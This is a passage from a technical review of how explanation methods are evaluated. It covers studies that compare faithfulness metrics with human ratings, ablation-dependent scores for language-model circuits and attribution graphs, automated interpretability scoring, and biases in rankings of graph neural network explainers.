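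The study should also report how well simple baselines, such as size and random edges, predict the same ratings, and give both explainer-level and item-level results.

Many metrics have adjustable settings, such as the share of edges that robust fidelity removes. If researchers choose the settings that make a metric agree best with a set of ratings, the agreement measured on those ratings will be too high. They need to fix the settings and then measure agreement on new molecules, preferably with new raters and with explainers that weren't used to choose the settings.

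## Do automatic metrics track human judgement in practice?

No published study appears to have correlated fidelity, or any similar metric, with people's ratings of the same explanatory subgraphs. Studies of explanations for image and tabular data have made this comparison, and most found a relationship that was weak or changed direction between tasks.

### The missing graph study

Automatic metrics are widely used nonetheless. In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting AI-generated explanations, all nine participants described automated metrics and judges as an increasingly popular way to measure quality, but they also had doubts about the results. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score".

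A few graph studies come close to testing whether automatic metrics track human ratings of subgraphs. Baghershahi and colleagues measured the faithfulness of GSPELL and GNNExplainer and collected expert ratings of both, but they reported the two sets of results separately. Comparing the averages wouldn't help, because a rank correlation between two explainers' scores and ratings can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Rathee and colleagues tested both faithfulness and plausibility, but people marked passages of text rather than rating subgraphs.

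Two other studies offer weak positive evidence. Liu and colleagues' raters preferred subgraphs that reproduced the model's prediction, but the raters could see the model's outputs. Fang and colleagues reported that their metrics matched volunteers' judgements, but did not quantify the agreement. The eBay study tested an explainer against experts but did not test a faithfulness metric.

### What the image studies found

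*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) makes the most direct comparison, testing people and an emotion-recognition network in the same way. Three explanation methods ranked the pixels in photographs of faces by importance. Sixty-two people judged whether each face was angry or happy from only the top-ranked pixels, which made up between 5% and 60% of the image, and the network classified faces masked in the same way. The network's accuracy is similar to Fidelity−, since the network sees only the highlighted pixels.

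People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, less accurate with layer-wise relevance propagation and least accurate with plain gradients. No method was clearly best on the network's results, and plain gradients sometimes came first. According to the paper's title, the two kinds of metric "are not correlated", but the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and a coefficient from only three methods would mean little. People also only had to recognise an expression, so a method could do well by making faces easy to see, regardless of what the network relied on.

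*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a more practical task. Its 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map of the important pixels, or three similar training images. The researchers compared participants' accuracy with three automatic scores, which all measure whether a heat map falls inside a box that people had drawn around the object, and so measure agreement with human annotations, not faithfulness.

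The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM heat maps on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They were between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dog breeds and for a second explainer on both datasets. The study's design probably kept the correlations low. As few as two people judged each pair of image and heat map, so the accuracy for one image could rest on two answers. The team also had to leave out images that the classifier had mislabelled, because the boxes mark the true object. The right answer was therefore always "yes", and accuracy was how often people accepted the label.

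Across all the ImageNet images, including mislabelled ones, people were 72.6% accurate with GradCAM, 72.1% accurate with heat maps from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier, and 72.4% accurate with only the confidence score. So GradCAM helped no more than heat maps that couldn't reveal anything about the classifier.

Asking people to predict the model should come closer to testing faithfulness. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied images along with the model's predictions and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the model's output on new images without explanations, so an explanation couldn't give the answer away. The team's usefulness score divides their accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score of 1 means no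 benefit:

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three explainers were significantly better than no explanation on the wolves and huskies, where the model relied on backgrounds such as snow. Three were significantly better on the leaves, and none on the foxes. Colin and colleagues compared these scores with Deletion, a metric much like Fidelity+ that measures how far the model's confidence falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the most faithful explainers by this measure were among the least useful.

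The explainers' usefulness also varied between tasks. Their rankings on the wolves and the leaves were almost unrelated, with a Spearman's rho of about −0.1. Saliency came joint last of the six explainers on the wolves and joint first on the leaves, so a metric that always ranked the explainers in the same order couldn't match both rankings.

### Larger and newer studies

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected 633,000 ratings of image explanations from 24 trained annotators. Five people rated each explanation on six questions. To measure faithfulness, the team combined necessity and sufficiency using a formula that Azzolin had helped develop for graphs. They tried four ways of perturbing the pixels, including ROAD, which tries to keep edited images close to the training data. These are the correlations with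 answers to the question of whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the predicted label:

| Metric | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| Faithfulness, uniform noise | 0.037 | −0.036 |
| Faithfulness, Gaussian noise | 0.036 | −0.032 |
| Faithfulness, ROAD | 0.029 | −0.047 |
| Sensitivity to uniform noise | −0.262 | −0.326 |
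| Sensitivity to Gaussian noise | −0.250 | −0.301 |
| Sparseness | −0.137 | −0.134 |

Even the highest correlation between ratings and faithfulness, 0.111, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. Ratings correlated more strongly with stability. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when noise is added to the image, so the negative correlations mean that people gave higher ratings to more stable explanations. But the team didn't put the sensitivity scores on a common scale, so part of this relationship may reflect which explainer produced each heat map. People also slightly preferred heat maps spread over more of the image.

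The correlations between these metrics and the ratings are all small but statistically significant according to the paper's p-values, although the paper concludes that none is significant. Each correlation also pools explanations of many images and models, so the table can't show whether the metrics would correctly rank two explanations of the same image.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) compared participants' opinions, their performance and automatic metrics in one experiment. Each of 166 participants saw one of three kinds of heat map and estimated how accurate an image classifier was. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups, although a sample this size can reliably detect only medium or large differences. GradCAM helped participants most, while guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Some metrics were associated with participants'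 performance, but often in a counterintuitive way.

Guided backpropagation worked best for people in the face experiment. Kares and colleagues say its heat maps mostly highlight edges, which may help someone recognise a smile but not estimate a classifier's accuracy.

The most recent of these studies, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), used tabular data. A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would change the prediction. For example, it might show that the model would classify a poisonous mushroom as edible if its smell were different. The team collected about 24 sets of ratings for each of 85 explanations and averaged the answers to five questions into one quality score.

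Of seven automatic metrics, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality overall (r = 0.307). It measures whether the altered input lies closer to training examples of its new class than to those of other classes. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with quality on the mushroom dataset but positively on the obesity dataset. On the heart disease dataset, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within each one.

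Even the direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), but the paper treats higher scores as better and never mentions reversing the scale. If the team didn't reverse it, every correlation has the wrong sign, and people preferred explanations with lower trust scores.

Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from combinations of metrics. Their best type of model did worse, on average, than always guessing the mean rating. This may be partly because each model had little data to learn from.

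### Why are the correlations so low?

Automatic metrics and human judgements often measure different things. Kazmierczak and colleagues' annotators could say whether an explanation matched their own reasoning without knowing anything about how the model reasoned. People also respond to presentation, which fidelity doesn't measure. Respondents to the *GnnXemplar* survey preferred text, and the only question without a significant preference used a subgraph that the team had chosen to be small and simple.

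This can't be the whole reason, because Colin and colleagues' participants had to predict the model's output and the relationship was still weak. The team suggests that heat maps show which regions the model used but not which features within them. A highlighted ear doesn't show whether the model responded to its pointed shape or its width. To test this idea, the team measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Explanations were less useful when the regions were more similar, and on the foxes every explainer highlighted similar-looking regions. But the study had only three datasets, so this correlation may largely reflect differences between them. The correlation also helps predict when heat maps will fail, but it doesn't help identify the best explainer.

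Complexity may matter too. On the wolves and huskies, simpler heat maps were more useful, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive.

A task can also be too easy or too hard to separate good explanations from bad ones. When Biessmann and Refiano showed 60% of the pixels, everyone recognised the emotion with every method. The methods differed most when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The fox task was too hard, since no explainer helped and there were no clear differences in usefulness for a metric to track. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest that lay people knew too little about dog breeds to do well on that task.

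A narrow range of explanations has a similar effect. All of Liedeker and colleagues' explanations came from one method, and their average quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale. Nguyen and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single explainer. But Kazmierczak and colleagues' faithfulness results covered 14 explainers, and their correlations were still tiny.

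Noisy ratings limit how strongly any metric can correlate with them, and Liedeker and colleagues report low agreement between individual raters. But noise does not explain Kazmierczak and colleagues' results well. On the question in the table above, a typical annotator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the most common answers. This figure overstates agreement, because the most common answers include each annotator's own ratings, but the ratings still seem consistent enough to allow a faithfulness correlation well above 0.11.

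The metrics may be noisy as well. In the same study, switching from black patches to ROAD changed the sign of the rank correlation between faithfulness and ratings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, warns that scores also depend on the size of the perturbed regions and on whether the researcher measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

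Liedeker and colleagues cite the M4 benchmark, in which common faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another. These metrics therefore can't all track human judgement closely. If two metrics each had a correlation of 0.9 with the same human ratings, they would have to correlate with each other at 0.62 or higher.

### Do these results carry over to graphs?

The results about metrics probably carry over to graphs better than the results about people. Kazmierczak and colleagues used a faithfulness formula from graph research, and removing bonds can disrupt a model's predictions just as removing pixels can. But few people can judge a molecule as easily as most can tell an angry face from a happy one, so for lay raters a chemistry task would probably resemble the dog-breed task more than the face task.

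The image studies also don't show what subject experts would do. The 11 experts Nguyen and colleagues tested were machine learning experts. The six who saw similar training images were 76.7% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heat maps. Liedeker and colleagues used a general online sample and left open whether their results apply to experts.

A highlighted nitro group may tell a chemist more about what a graph model uses than a highlighted ear does about an image model, because it shows which atoms are involved and how they connect. But this doesn't help if the model relies on something a subgraph can't easily show, such as the average number of edges per node. Usefulness might therefore track faithfulness more closely for some graph models than it did for images, but nobody has measured this.

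Colin and colleagues' experiment would be a good template for such a test. It cost about $50 per explainer for each task, though chemists would cost more than its online participants.

### Metrics built to resemble human judgement

Researchers can train a metric to predict people's ratings instead of relying on a faithfulness metric to match them. Kazmierczak and colleagues did this with the PASTA-score, which uses a pretrained model of images and text to predict how annotators would rate an explanation. They tested it on images and explainers that weren't in its training data. The best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with people's answers about whether an explanation matched their own reasoning, but only 0.25 with their answers about whether it was easy to understand.

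As a further check, the paper compares the PASTA-score's ranking of three explainers with one from an earlier study of human attention to images. The rankings disagree on the order of two explainers, although the paper describes them as consistent. The earlier study put RISE first and GradCAM second, while the PASTA-score put GradCAM slightly ahead of RISE.

A metric of this kind measures plausibility, so it is risky to optimise on its own. Heat maps generated purely to maximise the PASTA-score highlighted spurious regions and omitted other regions. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) notes that only a few metrics assess explanations from a human perspective and researchers have no agreed criteria for them. Its approach combines human and machine criteria.

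For graphs, the main proposal uses logic instead of ratings. In *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks*, BK, Ganesan and colleagues (2021) suggested checking subgraphs against several kinds of evidence, including related text, clusters of similar nodes and formal proofs. Kumar, Ganesan and colleagues (2022) developed the idea of using proofs into a demonstration in *Automated Evaluation of GNN Explanations with Neuro Symbolic Reasoning*. They had previously asked people to predict a model's output after seeing explanations, with "mixed results", and wanted a cheaper way to screen explanations before showing them to people.

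Their demonstration is on entity matching, in which a GNN predicts whether two records describe the same person or organisation. General rules come from experts or an existing database of concepts. The system turns the GNN's output into logical statements, and a program called a reasoner tries to prove the prediction from the statements and the rules. The metric is the number of explanations that the reasoner accepts.

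Suppose one rule is that two records with the same tax number belong to the same person. The reasoner can prove the match from an explanation that highlights a shared tax number, but not from one that highlights a shared surname and city, even if the GNN used the surname and city. The method therefore tests whether an explanation justifies the prediction, not whether it is faithful. It also has the familiar problem of not penalising large explanations, because adding facts never invalidates a proof in this kind of logic. An explanation that includes both complete records would pass whenever the tax number alone does.

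Neither paper compares the reasoner's verdicts with human ratings. BK and colleagues report no experiments, and Kumar and colleagues present a demonstration without measured results. A valid proof may still be a poor explanation for a person, since the people Halliwell and colleagues surveyed found some logically derived explanations much more intuitive than others.

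## How are subgraphs taken from inside language models judged?

An attribution graph shows which internal features of a language model led to a particular output. Researchers can measure how much of the model's computation a subgraph captures, but these faithfulness scores depend heavily on how they disable the rest of the model. They also have to check the node labels. Automatic labelling has roughly matched human labelling in the few comparisons so far, although language models did much of the scoring.

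### From a prompt to a labelled graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most of its layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor node in an explanatory subgraph.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each token, and many respond to something a person can name. For each prompt, the team then builds a local replacement model by swapping the MLPs for the transcoder, freezing the attention patterns at their values on that prompt, and adding an error term wherever the transcoder and the MLP disagree. The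 replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is:

edge(s, t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

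Hundreds of nodes may remain, so a person groups those that play the same role into labelled supernodes. For example, in a prompt that the model completes with the acronym DAG, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

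Chemists already know what a nitrogen atom is, but readers can't interpret a feature until someone labels it, and the label can be wrong even if the feature matters. The features also belong to a replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original by a different mechanism. Without the error terms and frozen attention, the replacement built with the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. The effects generally matched, with some deviations.

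### Completeness and replacement

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two usual scores, completeness and replacement. Completeness is the average share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error term.

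Suppose a token influences the output through a chain of three features. The three features and the output each get 95% of their influence from the previous node and 5% from an error term. The completeness score is then 0.95, but the replacement score is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, because the errors compound over the four steps. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports typical scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement.

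Larger graphs tend to score better on both replacement and completeness. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using all of a model's MLP neurons as nodes gives a perfect replacement score, though nobody could read such a graph. Graph size also affects a comparison in Birardi and Paulo's *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026). For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their automatic method scored 0.83 on completeness and 0.53 on replacement with 458 features, while a graph annotated by a person scored 0.70 and 0.30 with about 22. *Cross-Layer TopK* instead compares two transcoder designs at the same 360 features per token, and its own design leads by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness.

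Neither score depends on the labels, so renaming the "Texas" supernode "Norway" would change nothing.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Researchers also study circuits, which are subgraphs of a model's own components, such as attention heads. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, they ablate the other components by replacing their activations with uninformative values. This test is the equivalent of Fidelity− for circuits, and it has the same out-of-distribution problem.

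Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its score is the logit difference recovered:

score = 100% × (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", with ablation) / (the same difference in the full model)

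The circuit's discoverers reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the details of the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
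| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

An invented example shows why the last change matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.0/2.05, or 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Some of Miller and colleagues' prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly found that extreme scores on single prompts typically come from a tiny denominator, not from important edges missing from the circuit.

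The replacement values also affect what the circuit has to do. Setting activations to zero destroys all their information, including the fact that the answer should be a name. Replacing them with their averages over similar sentences preserves that fact, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

Miller and colleagues concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology" and demonstrated this on a tiny model compiled from a known program. One edge in the model carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing that edge breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under swapping. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed imperfect when researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit. All three matched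 the swapping circuit perfectly, once the team had adapted two of them to rank edges.

Later findings have been just as sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This difference was statistically significant in every model when the ablation used activations from other inputs, but in none when it used averages, and it reversed direction in two models when the ablation used zeros. Some results do hold up across ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) introduced a method for finding backup components that take over when others fail, which identified them with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 under four kinds of ablation.

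*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends using averages by arguing that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to overrate a circuit. That is reasonable as a general rule, but the scores above 100% show that an ablated model can also favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

### Automatic annotators against human ones

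Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and then group the descriptions into supernodes, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They compared the result with 15 graphs annotated by people. In the feature test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten described features belonged to it. In the text test, the model had to pick which five of ten texts activate the supernode's features.

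| Grouping | Feature test (%) | Text test (%) | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6 | 81.8 | 33.7 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8 | 81.7 | 26.9 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1 | 82.1 | 48.5 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1 | 54.7 | – |
| Chance | 10 | 50 | – |

The feature test favours the automatic method because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading the feature descriptions, and the test checks whether a model can match those same descriptions to the group. People can group features by other evidence, such as their connections in the graph. The wrong options also come from ungrouped features, so the test gets easier if a method leaves only irrelevant features ungrouped. On the text test, which uses real text, human and automatic groups of similar size score almost the same. Neither test uses the human labels, because a language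 model wrote new descriptions for the human groups too.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested human descriptions in *ADAG*, whose graphs use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. An expert and a language model each described eight supernodes that people had selected for the Dallas prompt. Another model, the simulator, read each description and predicted which input tokens drive the supernode or which outputs it promotes. For inputs, the average correlation between the predictions and the true values was 0.779 with the expert's descriptions and 0.774 with the model's. For outputs, it was 0.648 with the expert's and 0.812 with the model's.

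The paper calls the model's descriptions "vastly better" than the expert's on outputs, but each of the model's scores is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same simulator that scored them. The paper mentions no such selection for the expert. On inputs, the model only tied with the expert, even with this advantage.

These results are partly circular. If one language model writes a description and another scores it, a phrase that models decode easily can score well even if it would confuse a person. An error that both models make can also go unnoticed. Patel and colleagues repeated their tests with different judges and got similar results, but changing the judge can't correct a bias in the test itself.

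### Letting the traced model decide

A better check is to change the features and see what the traced model does. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. Their method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, for 97 of the 100 questions. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the method had not grouped them.

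GPT-5 mini was given the question while labelling and can presumably link Dallas to Texas, so it may have been biased towards finding a Texas supernode, although its instructions were to take names only from the feature descriptions. The team also found that suppressing the supernodes' activations made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

The doubling is the stronger evidence, because suppressing almost any features can work. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the language model Gemma 2 2B replace one state's capital with another's by suppressing the first state's features and amplifying the second's. Before they tuned the strength and choice of features, using their labelled features removed the original answer in 93% of swaps and produced the intended one in 31%. Random features, matched for number and layer, removed the original answer in 83% but produced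 the intended one in under 5%.

Their method, probe prompting, runs each feature on four or five related prompts and groups features by fixed rules, according to what they respond to. They compared it with the human-annotated Dallas graph by trying to redirect the answers for the 49 other states to Austin:

| Features amplified | States redirected (of 49) | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|
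| Automatic supernodes | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human supernodes | 38 | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 100 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 21 |
| 10 most influential | 3 | 10 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 200 |
| Human features, shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The automatic and human versions redirected about the same number of states, but the human version used about a twenty-fourth as many features, which would make it much easier to read. However, the features to suppress always came from the automatic method, even in the human version. All the results depend on a single annotated graph.

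The labelled versions had more chances to succeed. A state counted as redirected if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features worked, whereas the most influential features were tested only as a single set. In an earlier run, the team applied the automatic labels to those features and tested the combinations too, and the success rate for the top 200 rose from 2% to 82%. The extra attempts alone probably don't explain this rise, since the shuffled labels also had seven combinations and never worked. But the shuffled sets had less than a third of the human sets' influence, so they are an imperfect control.

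### Do automated interpretability scores match human ratings?

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated interpretability scores in 2023. In the version used by *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 reads five passages that strongly activate a feature and writes an explanation. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Two simpler versions followed. In detection, a model predicts which passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation.

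*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Bills and colleagues as evidence that explanations from language models align well with human judgement. It also found that people's scores correlated with a model's on image features, but it tested only two. Seven of its 16 participants did better than the model at recognising images that didn't activate the feature at all.

The clearest correlations come from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). People and language models looked for the "intruder", the one example that doesn't activate a feature. Across 56 features, the correlation between a person's accuracy and a model's ranged from 0.64 for the smallest of five models to 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of 40 features, the correlation between two people's accuracy was 0.87, so the best models agreed with a person almost as well as another person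 did. But the test contains no explanations, so it shows only that models and people agree on which features have a recognisable theme.

Two other studies compared models with people as judges of explanations or descriptions. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a model and three graduate students matched descriptions of 100 features to sets of text, and the model passed a statistical test for whether it could replace a human annotator (p = 0.03). *RouterInterp* (2026) found that a model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the study was small and could easily have missed a difference.

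Agreement with human judgement on one test doesn't validate every automated score, because the scores often differ for the same explanation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), detection and simulation scores for 800 explanations correlated at only 0.44. One feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation.

A feature's scores can also change with the random sample of activating examples used to compute them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features with different samples. Reliability ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 across four metrics and two models, where 1 would mean perfectly stable scores. Even with perfectly consistent human raters, a metric with a reliability of 0.35 could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.59 with their ratings. On three of the four metrics,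 the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a high score may not require an explanation. In stored fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 features, passages that activated the feature had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. The rule was given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

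Chen found no sign that the language models used the count, and doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong. On passages without such clues, another scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations with the right explanation and 0.013 with the wrong one, so the explanations carry some information. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without reading the explanation, which would serve the same purpose as edge betweenness in the eBay study.

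All of these studies judge one feature at a time. Even *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which took features from circuits, had crowdworkers rate them individually. No published study appears to have correlated completeness, replacement or ablation scores with people's ratings of whole attribution graphs.

People can judge a graph indirectly by looking at what happens when researchers use it to change a model's output. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built attribution graphs for an image generator and used them to choose which features to change. Annotators compared images from before and after each change without knowing which features the team had altered. In the five experiments that had three annotators, agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.71 to 0.80 after correcting for chance. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected an object's default colour more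 often than changing only the target feature. It also ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. But the team built about 150 graphs and followed up only those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the experiments don't measure how often such graphs are right.

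## What goes wrong when explainers are ranked against one another?

Published rankings of explainers contradict one another. Part of the reason is that the best explainer really does depend on the data and the model, but many comparisons also give some explainers an advantage. Amara and colleagues found three different winners on three kinds of data. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, found a fourth, and Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, recommend a fifth:

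| Comparison | Data | What the scores measured | Best explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara and colleagues | Graphs with planted motifs | Overlap with the motif | Personalized PageRank |
| Amara and colleagues | Ten real datasets | Necessity and sufficiency | Saliency |
| Amara and colleagues | Fraudulent eBay transactions | Necessity and sufficiency | GNNExplainer |
| Shokouhinejad and colleagues | Malware | The model's accuracy on the subgraph alone | Integrated Gradients |
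| Nerini and colleagues | Five datasets, with nodes and links | Several metrics | Input × Gradient |

Saliency scores each part of the input by the gradient of the model's output. It ranked first on the real datasets but had one of the lowest accuracies on every dataset with planted motifs, so a researcher who used only planted motifs would have discarded it. Amara and colleagues point out that gradient methods do well when node features carry information, but in their planted graphs every node has the same features.

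### Explanations of different sizes

A larger explanation usually preserves the prediction more easily, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal size. Applying the same threshold to every soft mask doesn't ensure this. With a threshold of 0.5, an explainer that gives most edges a weight of 0.6 returns nearly the whole graph, while one whose highest weight is 0.4 returns nothing. Keeping the same number of edges for every explainer, as Amara and colleagues do, is fairer, but papers need to state whether the two directions of an edge count separately, because ten edges could then be only five connections.

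Averaging fidelity over many thresholds doesn't solve the problem. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* rescales each explanation's weights to between 0 and 1, then averages fidelity over about 100 thresholds. Suppose two explainers rank ten atoms in the same order, but one gives only the top two weights near 1 and the rest near 0, while the other gives the top nine weights near 1. At most thresholds the first explainer keeps two atoms and the second keeps nine, so the second will usually look more sufficient despite the identical ranking.

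On planted benchmarks, telling an explainer the true size of the explanation can also raise its score. An explainer that ranks the six edges of a house first gets an F1 of 1 when it has to return six edges but only 0.75 when it has to return ten. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, only GNNExplainer and Gem were given the true size. Amara and colleagues gave it to every explainer, which is fair between them but makes them all look better than they would on real data, where nobody knows the right size. Reporting scores at several sizes avoids both problems.

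### Different ways of extracting the subgraph

The malware study shows how much the extraction rule can matter. In its program graphs, each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The usual rule, keeping the highest-weighted edges, often produced disconnected fragments, although the GNN had been trained on connected graphs. The team's alternative starts with the highest-weighted edge and repeatedly adds the highest-weighted remaining edge that touches the subgraph so far.

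With the same GNNExplainer weights, the connected subgraphs gave the model nearly twice the accuracy of the fragments at sizes below 90% of the original edges. The order of the explainers didn't change here, with the three gradient methods ahead of PGExplainer and GNNExplainer last. But the order can change, as in the tests by Rathee and colleagues, where a different cut-off moved GradCAM from first to last.

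Connected extraction also has a drawback. If a molecule has nitro groups at both ends, a connected subgraph must either leave one out or include the carbon chain between them. Researchers should apply the same extraction rule to every explainer, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second rule.

Converting between edge scores and node scores raises a similar problem. *Explaining the Explainers* gives each node the average score of its edges, so one important edge has little effect on the score of a node with 20 others. Amara and colleagues do the reverse, giving each edge the average score of its two nodes. The first conversion loses information from explainers that score edges, and the second loses information from those that score nodes.

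### Unequal tuning

Researchers often know how to tune their own method but run its rivals at default settings. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, compare their explainer with SubgraphX, which they run at a software library's defaults. Both methods use 20 simulations per subgraph search, but the new method also uses a list of motifs and scaling constants chosen for each dataset. Its full procedure repeats the search on altered copies of the graph, so equal simulations per search don't mean equal computation. The two methods' stability scores also come from different sets of graphs.

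SubgraphX might have lost anyway. A fairer test would give both methods the same tuning effort and the same number of calls to the model, then score them on the same new graphs.

### Poorly trained models

If a model has learned little, there may be no sensible pattern for an explainer to find. Amara and colleagues' GNN was 28.6% accurate on Actor, a network of film actors in five classes, where random guessing would give 20%. Most of the earlier papers they reviewed that reported their model's accuracy gave figures above 80%.

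They also scored correct and incorrect predictions separately on five datasets. Explainers generally did worse on the incorrect ones, and only Saliency could still explain the model's behaviour. The ranking can therefore depend on how often the model is wrong. Some researchers keep only the correct predictions, as *Explaining the Explainers* does and Amara and colleagues did for eBay. This makes the comparison cleaner, but an auditor often needs explanations of the mistakes. Reporting the two groups separately keeps the comparison clean and still shows how well each explainer handles mistakes.

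### A single random seed

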